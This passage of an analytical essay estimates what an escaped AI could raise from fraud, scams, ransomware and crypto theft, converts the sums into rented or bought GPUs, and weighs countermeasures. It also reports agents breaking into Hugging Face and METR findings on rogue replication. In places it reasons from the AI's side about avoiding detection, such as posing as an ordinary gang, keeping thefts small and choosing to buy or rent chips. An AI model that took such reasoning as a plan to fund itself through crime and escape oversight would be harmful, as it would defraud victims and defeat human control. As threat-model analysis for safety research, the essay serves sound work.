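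For the claim to hold, the market must be at least $4 billion a year to yield $200 million, or $6 billion to yield $300 million. The world market may well reach $4 billion, because the FBI counts only losses that victims report to it, and most of those victims are American. If its figure covers no more than three quarters of worldwide losses, the market is over $4 billion. So the claim is probably right at its lower end, as an estimate of gross income, but the reported losses alone don't support it.

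The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this kind of fraud, with an average loss of about $123,000. Taking 5% of the market would mean around 24 successful frauds a week. An AI with a thousand copies could surely write the emails, but it would have more trouble receiving the money. Victims mostly pay by bank transfer, and the FBI has a team that tries to stop these payments when victims report them quickly. If the bank closed each receiving account after one fraud, the AI would need about 24 new accounts every week, in the names of people willing to lend them.

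### Scams and ransoms

Investment scams are a larger source of money and seem to suit an AI better. They cost victims $8.65 billion in 2025, including $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency schemes (FBI). A scammer contacts the victim by text or on a dating app, wins their trust, and steers them to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammer demands taxes and fees.

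Online scams take a great deal of patient conversation. Criminal organisations in South-East Asia force victims of human trafficking to do this work in scam compounds. Software could do it without a compound, and the people scammed often pay in cryptocurrency, so the AI wouldn't need a bank account to receive the money. But no gang has exclusive control of such software, and the gangs would presumably use it too.

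Reported ransomware losses were much smaller, at $32.3 million across 3,611 complaints. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low. It normally leaves out lost business and repair costs, some victims report no amount, and others report directly to a local FBI office. One recently extradited suspect faces charges involving $500 million in extortion demands. Victims don't always pay what is demanded, but a case of that size suggests that the official total misses most of the crime.

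The table applies METR's 5% to each pool and then deducts 20% for conversion. It deducts nothing for frozen funds, an assumption that favors the AI.

| Pool | Yearly losses | 5% share | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email payment fraud, 2025 | $3.05 billion | $152 million | $122 million |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams, 2025 | $7.2 billion | $360 million | $288 million |
| Ransomware, 2025 (reported) | $32 million | $1.6 million | $1.3 million |
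| Crypto hacks not blamed on North Korea, 2026 to late October | about $1.3 billion | $65 million | $52 million |

An AI with 5% of all four would have about $460 million a year to spend, close to the upper end of North Korea's range in an ordinary year. The money would come from thousands of small crimes rather than one big haul, so it would arrive steadily, which would suit an AI that has to pay for its machines every week.

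There is little evidence for the 5% share, though. In a market with thousands of criminals, a newcomer with 5% would be among the largest. The AI's income would rise or fall in proportion to its share, and the FBI's figures don't show whether it could get 0.5% or 20%.

### From dollars to chips

The price of compute determines what the money buys. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, or $25,842 for a full year. The hourly price is about three times the round figure of $1 in Segerie's 2024 post. The 8,400 AI hackers that would have cost $39 million a year at the old price would now cost about $116 million.

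METR's 2024 analysis used 10,000 H100-equivalents as a mark of large scale. Renting that many for a year costs $258 million. With the losses assumed for Binance, a thief would have to steal about $560 million to cover the rent. If the AI used email fraud and lost only the 20% conversion cost, it would need to take $323 million, or 10.6% of the losses victims reported to the FBI, about twice METR's 5%.

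The next table converts three yearly sums at 46 cents per stolen dollar. The low case is a single theft of $39 million, the average for North Korea's thefts excluding the five largest.

| Case | Stolen | Usable | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average theft | $39 million | $18 million | 700 |
| North Korea's average year without Binance | $650 million | $300 million | 11,600 |
| North Korea in 2026, to late October | $7.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 132,000 |

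The middle case narrowly passes METR's mark, but the result depends on the rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for rentals completed in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At the advertised price, the money raised in the middle case would rent 9,700 chips. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 on 1 October. The same money would rent 7,600 chips at that rate. An anonymous customer with a doubtful payment history is unlikely to get the best rate.

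Rising prices have also made it harder for small buyers to rent chips. H100 rents had risen about 35% in 2026 when the venture capital firm a16z examined them in the autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so the same income rents about a quarter fewer chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar price, $2.82, but its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so even a thief with plenty of money may have to wait behind customers with contracts.

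The AI could buy chips instead of renting them. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips, found single cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. At $30,000, a card costs as much as 14 months of rent, not counting the server, the building and the electricity. An AI would do better to rent if it expected the police to find its site within a year, but much better to buy if it could keep the site for three years, because after the first year or so it would pay for little more than electricity.

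### What each sum could and could not do

The $18 million in the low case would rent about 87 eight-chip machines for a year, which would draw a little under a megawatt. If 160 chips can run 300 copies of a very large model, as in the earlier estimate, the AI could run 1,300 copies all year, enough to survive and keep stealing. This sum would also be the easiest to spend, because the AI could split the rentals among many accounts. It wouldn't make the AI much more independent, because someone else would own every machine.

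With $300 million, the AI could run nearly 22,000 copies of itself, more than two and a half times the number of North Korea's hackers. It could instead buy about 10,000 cards, but it would then have no money left for the equipment needed to run them. It couldn't pay for a $1 billion training run (the invented price in the example about selling weights), so it would probably have to keep using the model it escaped with while its former developer moved ahead.

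With $3.4 billion, the AI could pay that training bill three times over. The 132,000 chips could run almost 250,000 copies and would need about 165 megawatts, plus cooling. The AI couldn't assemble that much hardware from small anonymous rentals, so whether anyone would sell it so much, knowingly or not, matters more at this point than how much money it has. A large part of the $3.4 billion would probably stay unspent in the first year, as most of North Korea's Binance haul has.

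All three sums are small compared with what the companies that build AI spend. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The $3.4 billion is 0.47% of that, or about 41 hours of the four companies' investment. The amount North Korea raises in an ordinary year equals three and a half hours of it.

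The average firm among the four would have about 600 times the money of an AI raising $300 million a year, and 53 times that of an AI raising $3.4 billion. Xu and Shulman assumed that the developer would have between 100 and a million times the resources of its escaped copy, so the first ratio fits their range and the second falls a little below it. The real gap is wider, because corporate investment also buys buildings and equipment that last for years, whereas rent buys one year of use. An AI funded by theft couldn't outspend its developer, but it might not need to if its only goal was to keep running or to do harm.

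### Better thieves, and more of them

Greater skill is the most obvious way an outlaw AI could raise more money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an unleashed AI could borrow the methods of rogue states, including cyber theft and blackmail. It says a sufficiently advanced system might improve on these methods at scale, copy itself to scattered data centres and use the money for more ambitious projects. The passage doesn't estimate how much such a system would earn, but the mechanism is plausible because each theft can pay for copies that prepare the next one.

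METR (2026) found that current agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. The agents did significantly worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of what an adversary would do. A thief needs those abilities to spend six months inside an exchange without being noticed. Improving them could raise an AI's gross theft much more than improving its programming, because the biggest hauls have come from deceiving people.

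However, a rogue AI's income would depend on how its skills compared with its competitors'. One commenter on rogue AIs' finances notes that anyone with GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, while a business that relied on it today would quickly lose to competitors with newer models. A rogue AI would face competition in crime too, since human criminals evidently already use AI. In 2025, victims reported $893 million in losses to the FBI in complaints that involved AI. An escaped AI could take a large share of several markets at once only while it was well ahead of everyone else's models.

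If an AI and North Korea both stole from exchanges, they could take more in total as well as compete for some of the same money. But each theft would also alert the exchanges they both target. If North Korea had recently used the method the AI was planning, the victim might already have changed its procedures.

### What the victims learn

Better defences don't always reduce how much a thief steals. When banks tightened their security after the Bangladesh theft, North Korea moved on to cryptocurrency and stole far more. A forecast of how much an AI could raise therefore has to allow for new targets as well as the loss of old ones.

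Suppose that a method brings in $1 billion in its first year and that victims' improvements cut the yield by 30% every year after that. Over its whole life it produces

$$\frac{1}{1-0.7} \approx 3.3$$

billion dollars. An AI with one such method would run down within a few years. If it found a new one of the same size every year, its income would climb towards $3.3 billion a year and stay there. North Korea's record looks more like the second case, although with Binance dominating the figures it's hard to see any steady trend.

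Defenders could also reduce what a thief keeps. If stablecoin issuers had held every suspicious transfer on the night of the Binance theft, the thieves would have lost the $786 million they exchanged in time. With a 20% conversion cost, that would have lowered their usable proceeds from $2.9 billion to about $2.3 billion.

### When people learn that the thief is an AI

The Korea Times reports that after the Binance theft, the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority jointly urged crypto companies to block transactions linked to the stolen coins. They could issue the same alert about an AI's wallets. Governments would probably also treat a rogue AI as more than a fraud case, and their response could make every term in the formula worse for the AI at once.

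Because the terms multiply, moderate changes in several of them can greatly reduce the total. Suppose that companies and police freeze 60% of an AI's takings instead of 42%, and that frightened brokers raise the cost of conversion to 50%. Each stolen dollar then yields 20 cents, down from 46. If the AI stole $650 million, as North Korea does in an ordinary year, it would be left with $130 million, enough for about 5,000 chips, which is half of METR's mark. If it also stole half as much because exchanges were on guard, it could buy only about 2,500.

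The AI therefore has a reason to pass for an ordinary gang and to keep its thefts small. But if it never stole more than $39 million at a time, to stay out of the news, it would need 17 such thefts a year to match North Korea's ordinary total. Each would leave traces on the public ledger that investigators could later connect. An AI might rationally raise far less than it could, so an estimate of the most it could steal might overstate what it was likely to have.

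The amount raised would also depend partly on chance. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Similar confusion about who committed a theft would delay the harsher response.

### Why METR's researchers disagreed

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs reaching a large scale, yet METR's own researchers disagreed about whether rogue AIs would get there. The finding is compatible with that disagreement because even if no single barrier stops nearly every attempt, several lesser ones could together stop most of them.

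People can disagree widely about an AI's overall chance of success even if none of them thinks any single step is close to impossible. As an invented example, suppose an AI must earn money, convert it, obtain chips, keep them running and outcompete rivals. Someone who gives each of these five steps an independent 80% chance arrives at 33% overall, while someone who gives each step 60% arrives at 8%. The steps probably aren't independent, because an AI clever enough for one is likely to be good at the others, and this would raise both figures.

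Criminal markets are the main reason to think an AI could raise money on a large scale, since a few per cent of existing fraud would pay for thousands of chips. However, criminals with similar AI would compete for the same victims, and the AI would still have to find someone to sell it the chips. The arithmetic above is consistent with both views. At current prices, METR's 5% of email fraud would pay for about 4,700 chips, under half the mark, if the market is no bigger than the reported losses. If the world market is $6.5 billion, 5% would be enough to reach the mark.

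In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that AI agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources for rogue replication. It extrapolated the trend in the length of programming tasks that agents can finish half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. On pessimistic assumptions, that length would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Most reasonable methods gave less than 20 hours, which METR still considered too short for rogue replication to be a danger.

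The reasoning relied on agents performing worse at everyday tasks than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. An AI evading fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable at much more complicated work. METR also warned that the forecast applied only to models that stayed on the trend, which a breakthrough could upset.

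The period that forecast covered ended in spring 2026. The 2026 finding of weak judgement and stealth suggests that part of the gap remained, but it describes the agents METR had tested by then. Someone who expects those weaknesses to disappear soon has good reason to expect a large rogue population too, provided the AI can also get the chips.
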